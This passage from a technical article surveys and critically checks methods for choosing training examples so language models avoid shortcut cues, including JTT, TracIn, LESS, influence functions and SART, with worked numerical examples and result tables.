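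$$z_i = (1-\alpha)\,f(x_i) + \alpha\,f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ computes the representation and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always contributes at least half. The label stays the same, and the minority examples are unchanged. Mixing a sentence pair that has high word overlap with a low-overlap pair that has the same label makes overlap less predictive of the label.

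On the shifted sentence-pair tests described earlier, InterpoLL beat JTT by an average of 4.9 points. It also helped larger models, raising T5 with 3 billion parameters from 70.8% to 77.3% on average across five shifted test sets. In the doubtful runs with 5% label noise, InterpoLL scored 63.9% on HANS, far above every other method. It does not repeat the mislabelled examples, which may explain some of that lead.

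These tasks have only two or three labels, so a minority example with the right label is easy to find. Worked solutions are harder to match, because two word problems may both have the answer 8 but need different equations. A mixture of their representations would then have no single correct solution.

### When easy problems need only simple reasoning

A problem can also be easy because it takes little reasoning. Suppose a set of word problems has 900 aligned and 100 conflicting examples, and half of each kind take one step and half take six. The first model ignores the cue. It solves every one-step problem by correct arithmetic and fails 40% of the six-step ones. The error set then contains 180 aligned and 20 conflicting problems, so the cue is still right 90% of the time. JTT would give more weight to six-step problems and leave the shortcut as useful as before. Dropping every problem that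 the model solved would also preserve the correlation, and it would remove all the one-step problems.

Models may need easy examples to learn. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, accuracy stayed at chance. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough for the model to learn. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples. After a stricter round of filtering on SNLI, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the remaining examples were harder for people too.

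Bi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing LLMs to Their Logical Reasoning Bound*, measured complexity directly. They used a language model to translate logic questions into formal expressions, then scored each question from 0 to 1 based on the number of expressions, their nesting depth and the number of steps in the answer. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions from different score ranges. Dropping questions below 0.2 reduced errors compared with using all the data. Dropping those above 0.9 as well raised the error rate again, and keeping only questions from 0.3 to 0.7 was much worse.

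Bi and colleagues attribute that last result to having too little data. But they report a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.526 and a standard deviation of 0.204, so about two-thirds of the questions should fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The narrow range of difficulty may have hurt more than the smaller amount of data. Their experiments had no known shortcut, so they show how complexity affects accuracy but not how it affects robustness.

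### Choosing worked solutions

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on long solutions written by stronger models, and they usually have more solutions than they need. *LIMO* (2025) and s1, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), became starting points for selecting among them. The second version of LIMO has only 800 carefully chosen mathematics problems, and s1 has about 1,000 questions. Common selection rules are to keep solutions with correct final answers, favour difficult problems, or choose a varied set.

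These rules can fail to remove shortcuts. Checking the final answer removes many bad solutions but keeps any that reached the right answer by a shortcut. If a problem counts as difficult when a reference model fails it, a problem with a wrong answer key looks difficult, as it would in JTT. Developers also use solution length as a sign of difficulty, but a solution may be long just because the model that wrote it is wordy. Problems on different topics can still share a cue, since problems about shopping, farming and travel could all pair "altogether" with addition. Some diversity rules compare the examples' gradients instead of their topics.

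Another approach is to keep the solutions that seem most natural to the student, judged by their average log-probability. For a solution with $n$ tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$ to question $x$, this is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, x)$$

where $P$ is the student's probability for each token given the question and the tokens before it. The idea is that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself. The score is the loss per token with its sign reversed, so this rule keeps the examples with the lowest loss, while JTT emphasises the ones the model gets wrong. Applied across different problems, it could therefore favour aligned examples. Applied to several solutions of the same problem, it leaves the mix of problems unchanged, but it can still favour a style of writing.

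### How step length distorts the score

In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Miao and colleagues had four reasoning models each write five solutions to each of the 800 LIMO problems. They then used average log-probability to keep 5 of the 20 solutions to each problem. The solutions they kept tended to have longer steps, meaning more tokens in each paragraph or sentence of reasoning.

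The cause is the first token of each step. A new step can begin in many ways, so the model gives any one opening a low probability. In one 8-token step, the first token had a log-probability of −6.69 and the average was −2.15. In a 58-token step, the first token had almost the same log-probability, −6.68, but the average was −0.41 because many easier tokens followed.

If $Z$ is the share of tokens that begin a step, $f$ is the average log-probability of those tokens and $r$ is the average for the rest, then

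$$s = Zf + (1-Z)r$$

Suppose two solutions have 120 tokens each, with $f = -6$ and $r = -0.3$ in both. One has 12 steps of 10 tokens, so $Z = 0.1$ and $s = -0.87$. The other has 3 steps of 40 tokens, so $Z = 0.025$ and $s = -0.44$. The rule ranks the second higher, although the two differ only in where their steps begin.

Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. ASLEC-DROP leaves out the first token of every step and averages the rest, so both invented solutions score −0.3. ASLEC-CASL keeps the first tokens but estimates the effect of $Z$ by linear regression,

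$$s = \beta_1 f + \beta_2 r + \gamma Z + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error, and then uses $s - \gamma Z$ as the score.

They compared both with the plain average and with Local LP, an existing method that averages log-probability within each step, using only a few earlier steps as context, and then across steps. The students trained on the selected LIMO solutions and took four mathematics tests. These are their average scores:

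| Student | Plain average | Local LP | ASLEC-DROP | ASLEC-CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.4% | 44.1% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8% | 65.8% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.8% | 30.6% | 40.6% | 45.4% |

Wang and colleagues report average gains over Local LP of 6.28 points for ASLEC-DROP and 9.08 for ASLEC-CASL across LIMO and a second dataset. The averages printed for the second dataset do not match the individual scores beside them. Recomputing those averages gives larger gains of about 7.8 and 10.7 points.

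First tokens may not explain all of this. In the two example steps, leaving out the first token narrows the gap in average log-probability only from 1.74 to about 1.21, because other tokens in the short step were also unlikely. ASLEC-CASL makes a smaller adjustment, yet it performed better than ASLEC-DROP. It would close only about an eighth of the gap between the two invented solutions with $\gamma$ at −0.680, the value fitted to all the LIMO solutions.

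Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the solutions with the lowest ASLEC-CASL scores, which should be the least natural to the student. Averaged over the four students and four tests, accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 54.1% when choosing the highest scores and 43.0% with Local LP. Choosing the lowest scores therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain over Local LP. One likely reason is that the older methods took most of their solutions from a single source model, while selection by the corrected scores drew more evenly on all four source models. The comparison does not include a random choice of solutions, which would show whether the log-probability score adds anything beyond this more even mix.

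Before training, a practitioner can compare the kept and discarded solutions to see whether selection favors certain step lengths, total lengths or source models. If the problems contain a known cue, comparing how often the cue agrees with the answer in each set would also show whether selection has strengthened the shortcut.

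## Choosing examples with a trusted validation set

A high loss can mean that a training example conflicts with a shortcut or that its label is wrong, and methods such as JTT cannot distinguish the two cases. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual methods for noisy labels favour examples with low loss, while those for rare groups favour examples with high loss. They argue that correcting a biased training set is ill-defined without some unbiased data for comparison.

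A trusted validation set, free of the shortcut and with checked labels, provides that comparison. For "altogether", it might contain 40 problems, ten for each combination of operation and word. We can then judge a training example by whether training on it would lower the loss on those 40 problems, rather than by how hard it is. A correctly labelled conflicting problem should lower the loss, and a mislabelled one should usually raise it. The training set needs no group labels.

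### The first-order rule

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $s$, and $g_V$ the gradient of the average validation loss $L_V$. A training step on $s$ alone, with step size $\eta$, changes the parameters by $-\eta g_s$. If the step is small, the validation loss changes by roughly its slope times that movement:

$$L_V(\theta - \eta g_s) \approx L_V(\theta) - \eta\, g_V \cdot g_s$$

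The inner product $g_V \cdot g_s$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The step lowers the validation loss if this sum is positive and raises it if the sum is negative.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first ties "altogether" more firmly to addition, and raising the second makes the model better at working out the operation from the story. On the balanced validation set, the first kind of change increases the loss and the second reduces it, so let $g_V = (1, -2)$. With a step size of 0.1, three training problems have these effects:

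| Training problem | Gradient | Inner product | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, with a vague story | (−3, −1) | −3 + 2 = −1 | +0.1 |
| Aligned, with a clear story | (−1, −2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | −0.3 |
| Conflicting | (2, −2) | 2 + 4 = 6 | −0.6 |

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so both aligned problems strengthen the shortcut. But the one with the clear story also teaches the intended method, and it helps on balance. Group weighting would give both problems the same weight.

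### Adding up the effects over training

An example's effect changes as the model learns. TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, therefore adds up the inner products over a training run. Ideally it would do so at every step that used the example, but that would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version uses $K$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

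$$\text{TracIn}(s, v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla \ell_s(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla \ell_v(\theta_k)$$

Here $v$ is a validation example, and $\theta_k$ and $\eta_k$ are the parameters and step size at checkpoint $k$.

On a small network for handwritten digits, the change in loss predicted by the first-order rule at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Using few checkpoints loses some accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. Garima and colleagues advise against relying on the final checkpoint alone, because gradients become tiny once training has converged. Using only the final checkpoint may also miss examples that taught the model a shortcut early in training.

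TracIn can help find wrong labels without a trusted set, by measuring how much training on each example lowers the loss on that same example. Mislabelled examples tend to score highly because little else in the data supports their labels. When Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs, the top-scoring fifth of the examples contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The top fifth under each of two other methods contained fewer than half of them.

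### LESS and language models

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to choose fine-tuning data for language models. They started with about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses, and kept 5% for each target task:

1. Fine-tune a model on a random 5% of the data for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each.
2. Compute every candidate example's gradient at each checkpoint, and compress it.
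3. Compare it with the average gradient of a few examples of the target task, and keep the candidates that match best.

The warm-up in the first step provides checkpoints for computing the scores. Without it, the process would be circular, because the scores depend on the checkpoints and the checkpoints would depend on which examples the scores had selected. To make the comparison practical, Xia and colleagues train only a small set of added parameters, less than 2% of the model's size, and then use random projection to reduce each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products.

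LESS also replaces the raw training gradient with the step taken by Adam, because language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter using past gradients. It then divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives their cosine similarity. Without this division, the method would select short responses too often, because averaging over fewer tokens tends to give a larger gradient. In the two-parameter example, the cosines are −0.14, 0.60 and 0.95, so the order stays the same.

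On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, LESS used 69 validation examples. Llama-2-7B scored 41.5% after training on the selected data, compared with 38.9% for a random 5% and 43.2% for all the data. Mistral-7B scored 56.0% with the selected data, 54.5% with a random 5% and 53.0% with all the data. Without the warm-up, Llama's average over BBH and two other benchmarks fell from 49.3% to 46.2%, about the same as with random selection. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, but they can be reused for later target tasks.

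Xia and colleagues did not design LESS to remove shortcuts, and its scoring rule could make it less effective for that purpose. When the validation set has several subtasks, LESS scores each candidate by its best match with any one of them. If a practitioner entered aligned and conflicting problems as separate subtasks, an aligned example could score highly by helping only with the aligned problems. Averaging the gradient over all the groups, as in the example above, avoids this.

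Unequal weights on the validation examples could do similar damage. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, pair a good and a bad response to each target question, and give more weight to questions where the model already prefers the good one. The weight is

$$\pi = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the model's probabilities for the two responses, adjusted for length. A model that relies on a shortcut might have $\pi = 0.9$ on aligned problems and 0.1 on conflicting ones. A balanced validation set would then count each aligned problem nine times as heavily, which would bring the shortcut back into the comparison. Lin and colleagues tested general benchmarks and harmful fine-tuning data, where this problem need not arise.

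Their experiments also show smaller and less consistent gains for LESS on newer models. With Qwen3-8B, LESS scored higher than random selection on competition mathematics (23.8% vs. 22.5%) but lower on a broad knowledge test (74.7% vs. 75.3%). With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it scored lower on BBH (68.0% vs. 69.4%).

### What the inverse Hessian corrects for

TracIn estimates how training on an example changed the validation loss during a particular run. Influence functions estimate how removing the example and retraining the model to minimum training loss would change the validation loss.

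At a minimum, the gradients of all $N$ training examples cancel out. Removing example $s$ leaves a gradient of $-g_s/N$, so the parameters move until the other examples' gradients balance it. How far they move depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how quickly its slope changes in each direction. The parameters shift by about $H^{-1}g_s/N$, and multiplying this by the validation gradient gives

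$$L_V(\theta_{-s}) - L_V(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_V^{\top} H^{-1} g_s$$

where $\theta_{-s}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $s$. A positive value means that removing the example would raise the validation loss, so the example was helpful.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. Suppose the curvature in the two-parameter model is 2 for the cue parameter and 1 for the other. Removing an example then moves the cue parameter half as far as it would if the curvature were 1. Without the factor $1/N$, the scores become −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 for the aligned problem with the vague story, −0.5 + 4 = 3.5 for the one with the clear story, and 1 + 4 = 5 for the conflicting problem. The problem with the vague story, which looked harmful before, now looks slightly helpful.

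This correction assumes that training has reached a minimum, but Garima and colleagues object that modern networks rarely get close to one. They also point out that removing one of two near-identical examples changes almost nothing, even if the pair matters a great deal. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian, because the full matrix for a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries.

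### Weights learned during training

Ren and colleagues use the inner products as weights and recompute them at every training step. For each batch of training examples, they set

$$w_s = \frac{\max(0,\; g_V \cdot g_s)}{\sum_j \max(0,\; g_V \cdot g_j)}$$

and then take an ordinary step on the weighted loss. If all the inner products are negative, every weight is 0. In a batch made up of the three problems above, the products −1, 3 and 6 give weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The extra calculations make training take about three times as long.

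In one experiment, a network learned to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart when the nines outnumbered the fours by up to 200 to 1. With a validation set of only ten images, balanced between the two digits, the error rate rose by about 2 percentage points at 200 to 1, while standard balancing methods did much worse.

The gradients may not account for all of the improvement from learned weights, because random weights sometimes do almost as well. When Ren and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the labels in a set of photographs, ordinary training scored 68.0%, learned weights 86.9%, and a control with weights drawn at random at each step 86.1%. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. When the wrong labels all pointed to a single class, random weights helped much less, scoring 69.5% compared with 86.7% for learned weights.

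*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a later variant that uses a clean set to learn a function that maps an example's loss to its weight. If the loss is the function's only input, it gives a mislabelled problem and a conflicting one the same weight whenever their losses are equal, so the variant loses the main advantage of comparing gradients.

### Pruning worked solutions by influence

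In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to the LIMO mathematics solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO for ten passes and compared its answers before and after on MATH500, a subset of the MATH competition problems. This gave them one set of questions that the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning and another that it answered correctly only before.

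For each of these questions, they estimated how much each LIMO solution had pushed the model towards the response it gave after fine-tuning. A strong push is good on fixed questions, where that response is right, and bad on broken questions, where it is wrong. They used the loss on the response because correctness jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient.

They tried three pruning rules. The first dropped the 20% of solutions that contributed least to the fixed answers. The second dropped the 10% that contributed most to the broken ones. The third dropped 10% that did badly by both measures. Each rule used a solution's average rank across questions as well as its average score, so that a few questions with extreme scores could not determine the result.

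They then fine-tuned the original model on each pruned set. The table includes two other selection methods. RDS+ keeps solutions whose internal representations resemble those of the validation problems, and Mid-PPL keeps solutions that the model predicts neither very well nor very poorly.

| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 29.7% |
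| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| Random 90% | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Mid-PPL 90% | 80.5% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| RDS+ 90% | 80.2% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| Influence, fixed answers, 80% | 79.2% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 15.0% |
| Influence, broken answers, 90% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Influence, combined, 90% | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 16.5% |

The combined rule was best or tied for best among the fine-tuned models on all four tests, but its lead was small. On GSM8K it beat random pruning by 2.7 points and Mid-PPL, which takes much less compute, by only 0.6. On OlympiadBench it tied with RDS+. Random pruning also beat the full dataset on every test, so part of the gain may not depend on which solutions were dropped. On the 2024 AIME competition, no version of the model reached 1%.

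Humane and colleagues trained each model only once, so the differences could be due to chance, and the random error on these scores has to be calculated separately. They used MATH500 both to compute the influence scores and to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so the MATH500 results are not an independent test.

The benefit did not clearly carry over to another model. When Humane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the sets chosen with Llama, the best method varied from test to test. On GSM8K, every fine-tuned version scored between 95.6% and 95.9%, up from 95.4% before fine-tuning. On AMC 2023, the combined rule and random pruning both scored 57.8%, while Mid-PPL scored 61.3%. A solution's value may depend on what the model has already learned, but Qwen also had little room to improve on GSM8K.

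None of these tests contains a known shortcut, so the results show an effect on accuracy but can't show one on robustness. The same comparison would be more informative if the validation set included conflicting problems, because the broken questions would then include cases where fine-tuning had taught the model to follow the cue.

### When good examples repeat each other

All these scores rate examples one at a time, so two copies of a helpful problem both get high scores. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS has this weakness. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for it by adding a second-order term. They estimate that adding a set of examples $S$ changes the validation loss by

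$$-\frac{1}{N}\, g_V^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_V\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{s \in S} H^{-1} g_s$$

where $H_V$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first part is the ordinary sum of influences. The second grows with the square of the combined shift, so it penalises examples that push the model in the same direction.

Suppose the first term gives a predicted loss reduction of 0.30 for one problem and the second subtracts 0.05, for a net gain of 0.25. For two identical copies, the terms are 0.60 and 0.20, so the net gain is 0.40, less than twice the gain from one copy. A third copy raises the net gain to 0.45, and a fourth lowers it to 0.40.

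Heo and colleagues show that in binary logistic regression, two similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label but make each other more valuable if their labels differ. By analogy, an addition problem and a multiplication problem that are worded alike and both contain "altogether" should be worth more together than the sum of their separate scores.

They tested the correction by choosing 5% of the LESS data for Llama 3.1 8B, picking one example at a time and penalising overlap with those already chosen. They repeated each experiment five times. These are the results for two mathematics tests and the average over all seven tasks:

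| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 24.7% | 63.0% |
| Additive influence | 19.4% | 20.6% | 57.3% |
| LESS | 41.8% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| RDS+ | 58.4% | 24.7% | 61.1% |
| Influence with interactions | 52.7% | 30.9% | 66.9% |

Additive influence scored below random selection on six of the seven tasks, though by less than half a point on two of them. The version with interactions beat random selection on all seven tasks and every other method on five. In a smaller experiment with images, additive influence picked most of its examples from a few classes, which supports redundancy as the explanation for its low scores.

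LESS scored 8.8% on AQuA, where guessing among the five options would score about 20%, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. On GSM8K, RDS+ did better than influence with interactions. Heo and colleagues suggest that retrieving similar problems works well there because GSM8K problems are so alike. That approach is risky for removing a shortcut, since problems that look alike may also share the cue the shortcut relies on.

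### Training on the trusted set directly

A practitioner could also skip the scores and train on the trusted examples themselves. Last-layer retraining, mentioned earlier, does this for classifiers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new last layer to a held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to about the level of Group DRO, without group labels for the training set:

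| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% when plain grey replaced them, so it had learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. Retraining the last layer reduces the weight it gives to the background. In tests with artificial images, this failed mainly when the misleading cue had perfectly predicted the label in training and was also far simpler than the target feature.

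Training on a small set alone is much less effective. Xia and colleagues found that using their validation examples as the training data badly hurt performance, but those sets contained only 9 to 285 examples. Ren and colleagues compared several uses of the same 100 clean photographs, ten for each class, when 40% of the other labels had been eligible to flip to a single class:

| Use of the clean photographs | Accuracy |
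|---|---|
| Not used | 59.5% |
| Train on them alone | 15.9% |
| Train on all the data, then fine-tune on them | 82.8% |
| Use them to learn weights | 86.7% |

Fine-tuning therefore achieved most of the gain. With only 15 clean images, learned weights lost about 2 points, while fine-tuning lost much more. Fine-tuning caught up at around 1,000 images. These results come from image classification and may not hold for language models, but they suggest using a few dozen trusted problems to steer selection, and trying brief fine-tuning on the trusted set once it has about a thousand. Humane and colleagues did not compare selection with fine-tuning on the trusted set.

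### Shortcuts the validation set does not expose

The scores protect only against shortcuts that fail on the validation set. Suppose "altogether" goes with addition there as often as it does in training. Strengthening the shortcut would then lower the validation loss, and its gradient might be (−2, −2) instead of (1, −2). The inner products for the three problems would become 8, 6 and 0. The aligned problem with the vague story, which was the most harmful before, would rank first, and the conflicting problem would rank last. The ShortcutScore that Cao and colleagues use in SART also relies on gradients from a validation set, so it has the same limitation.

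A validation set that exposes one shortcut may not expose others. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier on pictures with random backgrounds. Accuracy rose on other tests with unusual backgrounds. It rose only slightly on ImageNet-R, where the objects appear in unfamiliar styles and most of the shift is unrelated to backgrounds.

Small sets can also contain accidental cues. Suppose the 40 validation problems are half additions and half multiplications, and an unrelated word appears in five of them. The chance that all five need the same operation is about 5%. With 20 such words occurring independently, the chance that at least one of them predicts the operation perfectly is about 62%. Selection could then favour training examples that teach the model to rely on that word. A larger validation set reduces this risk, as does checking the set for such cues before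 using it.

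## Shortcut-aware reasoning training, examined step by step

Shortcut-aware reasoning training (SART), which Cao and colleagues published in March 2026, compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of a trusted validation set. Like earlier methods, it uses this comparison to give suspect examples less weight, but it also changes the direction in which those examples move the model. In the main experiments, accuracy on conflicting examples was 19.4% with ordinary training and 87.9% with SART. The formulas and the benchmark are simple enough to check by hand, and doing so affects how to interpret that gain.

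### Two signals and one weight

The first signal is the alignment of a training example $s$ with the validation set, which is the cosine similarity of their gradients:

$$a_s = \frac{g_s \cdot g_V}{\lVert g_s \rVert \, \lVert g_V \rVert}$$

SART counts an alignment below 0.3 as low. Of the three problems in the earlier two-parameter example, it would flag only the aligned one with the vague story, whose alignment is −0.14.

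The second signal is answer concentration, which measures how much of an example's gradient comes from the final-answer tokens rather than the reasoning before them. Cao and colleagues expect this to be high for shortcut examples, where the model can learn to produce the answer without learning much from the steps.

The ShortcutScore, $S$, combines the two signals. It rises as alignment falls and as answer concentration grows. The example's weight is then

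$$w_s = e^{-\lambda S_s}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weight drops. An example with an alignment of 0.1 and an answer concentration of 0.8 has a score of 0.5. With $\lambda = 3$, its weight is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22, while an example with a score of 0 keeps its full weight of 1. The same suspect example would have a weight of 0.61 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.08 with $\lambda = 5$.

These weights never drop an example completely, unlike those of Ren and colleagues, which can be zero. Ren and colleagues also rescale the weights within each batch so that the weighting doesn't change the effective learning rate. The exponential formula has no such rescaling, so if every example in a batch had a score of 0.5, the combined gradient would shrink to less than a quarter of its usual size.

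Answer concentration can also count against problems the model needs. Suppose a model that adds whenever it sees "altogether" trains on the van problem, where the right answer is 18. The model gives 18 a low probability, so the answer tokens produce a large gradient and the concentration is likely to be high. That raises the problem's score, although a high alignment should bring it back down.

### Changing the direction of the gradient

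SART makes two further changes to the gradients of suspect examples. One reduces the part of the gradient that comes from the answer tokens, by an amount that depends on a setting $\rho$. The other is a projection, which Cao and colleagues call gradient surgery:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \gamma\, \frac{g_s \cdot g_V}{\lVert g_V \rVert^2}\, g_V$$

The fraction measures how far the example's gradient points along the validation gradient. The formula subtracts that component, scaled by $\gamma$. The best reported results used $\gamma = 1$, which removes the component entirely.

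Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0), and two training examples have the gradients (−1, 4) and (1, 4). Training on the first would raise the validation loss, because its inner product with the validation gradient is −1. Training on the second would lower the loss, because its inner product is 1. The projection turns both gradients into (0, 4), which removes the first example's harm and the second's benefit, so both examples have the same effect on the model. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the second gradient would become (0.5, 4), and the example would lose half of its benefit.

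The original gradient surgery avoids this problem by projecting one task's gradient only if its cosine similarity with another's is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* for networks that learn several tasks at once, where a step that helps one task may hurt another. They attribute the harm to conflicting gradients combined with a large difference in gradient size and a steeply curving loss. They note that conflict alone is not harmful, because averaging the gradients still gives the right direction for the combined loss.

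A-GEM, introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018), is even closer to SART. It is meant for a model that learns tasks one after another and must not forget the earlier ones. The model keeps some examples from past tasks, and their gradient takes the place of SART's validation gradient. A-GEM uses the same formula as SART with $\gamma = 1$, but only if the inner product is negative, because the goal is to stop the loss on the stored examples from rising while still allowing it to fall. Both earlier methods would change (−1, 4) to (0, 4) and leave (1, 4) as it is.

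| Training gradient | Cosine with (1, 0) | Earlier methods | SART's formula, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4) | −0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (1, 4) | 0.24 | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (4, 1) | 0.97 | (4, 1) | (4, 1), above the threshold |

The helpful example's cosine is only 0.24, so the threshold of 0.3 does not protect it. The threshold would probably protect few examples in practice. Cao and colleagues report average alignments between −0.14 and −0.03, and in their plot the examples that do not promote the shortcut cluster around zero, so nearly all of them would also fall below 0.3.

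A fully projected gradient has an inner product of zero with the validation gradient, so a small step along it leaves the validation loss unchanged. If SART projected most examples, it would lose most of the direct progress that the validation set can measure, which is hard to reconcile with the large improvement Cao and colleagues report. The program may project only negative components, as the earlier methods do, and the printed formula may omit that condition. Alternatively, the projection may be less exact than it looks, because SART recomputes the validation gradient only every five steps. Their code is public, so readers can check which rule it applies.

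### The experiments

Cao and colleagues trained a 3.2-million-parameter model on three tasks built from synthetic rules, which they call arithmetic, financial analysis and causal reasoning. Each task had 2,000 training examples with a planted shortcut and 500 validation examples without it. A full SART run took about a minute per task on an Apple computer, roughly 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

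They compared SART with eleven other methods. These are averages over the three tasks for the most relevant ones:

| Method | Accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| JTT | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 69.0% | 19.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Data filtering | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Influence filtering | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

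Data filtering removes examples that the model predicts with more than 90% confidence after a short warm-up. Influence filtering removes examples that influence functions mark as harmful.

The paper's abstract says SART beats the strongest baseline by 16.5 points in accuracy and 40.2 points in conflicting accuracy. Both figures compare SART with influence filtering, which was the strongest baseline only in accuracy. Data filtering was stronger on conflicting examples, where SART beats it by 33.3 points.

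The lead also varies a great deal between tasks. These are the conflicting accuracies, with the best competing method for each task:

| Task | Ordinary training | Best competing method | SART | SART's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.2% | 50.4% (influence filtering) | 95.8% | 45.4 points |
| Financial analysis | 28.6% | 68.4% (data filtering) | 78.8% | 10.4 points |
| Causal reasoning | 26.4% | 69.2% (influence filtering) | 89.0% | 19.8 points |

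Cao and colleagues conclude that SART's advantage grows with task complexity, from arithmetic to financial analysis to causal reasoning. The table does not support this, because the largest lead is on arithmetic. The leads in ordinary accuracy (11.2, 16.8 and 7.0 points) do not rise in that order either.

Chance in the choice of test problems cannot explain these leads. Every single-task accuracy is a multiple of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 problems. At that size, the standard error of the smallest lead is about 2.8 points. The results therefore show that on these three tasks, a small model trained with SART, without using group labels, relied much less on a planted shortcut than the same model with ordinary training. SART also beat every competing method on every task.

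SART's reported reasoning-consistency score averaged 85.5%, compared with 55.9% for ordinary training. On arithmetic, this score equals accuracy for every method listed, so it provides no separate evidence there about how the model reached its answers.

### What the training labels reward

The problem SART had to overcome depends on what it means for 70% of the training data to follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. To illustrate one possible meaning, suppose each problem gives two digits, $a$ and $b$. The true rule gives yes if $a + b$ is at least 10, and the shortcut rule gives yes if $a$ is at least 5.

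The rules disagree on 25 of the 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9, which we assume are equally likely. In 15 of them, such as 6 and 2, the first digit is large but the sum is too small. In the other 10, such as 3 and 9, the first digit is small but the sum is large enough.

Assume also that a random 70% of the training labels come from the shortcut and the rest from the true rule. The source of a label matters only where the two rules disagree. In those examples, 70% of the labels are wrong, which is 17.5% of the whole training set.

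| | Share of training set | Label matches the shortcut | Label matches the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Rules disagree, label from the shortcut | 17.5% | Yes | No |
| Rules disagree, label from the true rule | 7.5% | No | Yes |

On this reading, the benchmark corrupts some of the training labels. The shortcut matches 92.5% of the labels, and the true rule matches only 82.5%. A model that fits these labels as well as possible will therefore follow the shortcut and score 0% on conflicting pairs.

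In the label-preserving reading, "70% follow the shortcut" means 70% of the examples are aligned, 30% are conflicting, and all are labelled correctly. The true rule would match every training label, while the shortcut would match only 70%. A model that still followed the shortcut would have failed to learn from 600 correctly labelled conflicting examples.

The published scores fit the label-corrupting reading better, at least for arithmetic. Ordinary training reached only 3.2% on conflicting examples, close to the 0% that the label calculation predicts. If the 600 counterexamples were correct, such a low score would be surprising for a rule this simple.

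The ordinary test provides another check. If a quarter of its problems are conflicting and a model solves all the aligned ones, then its overall accuracy should be 75% plus a quarter of its conflicting accuracy:

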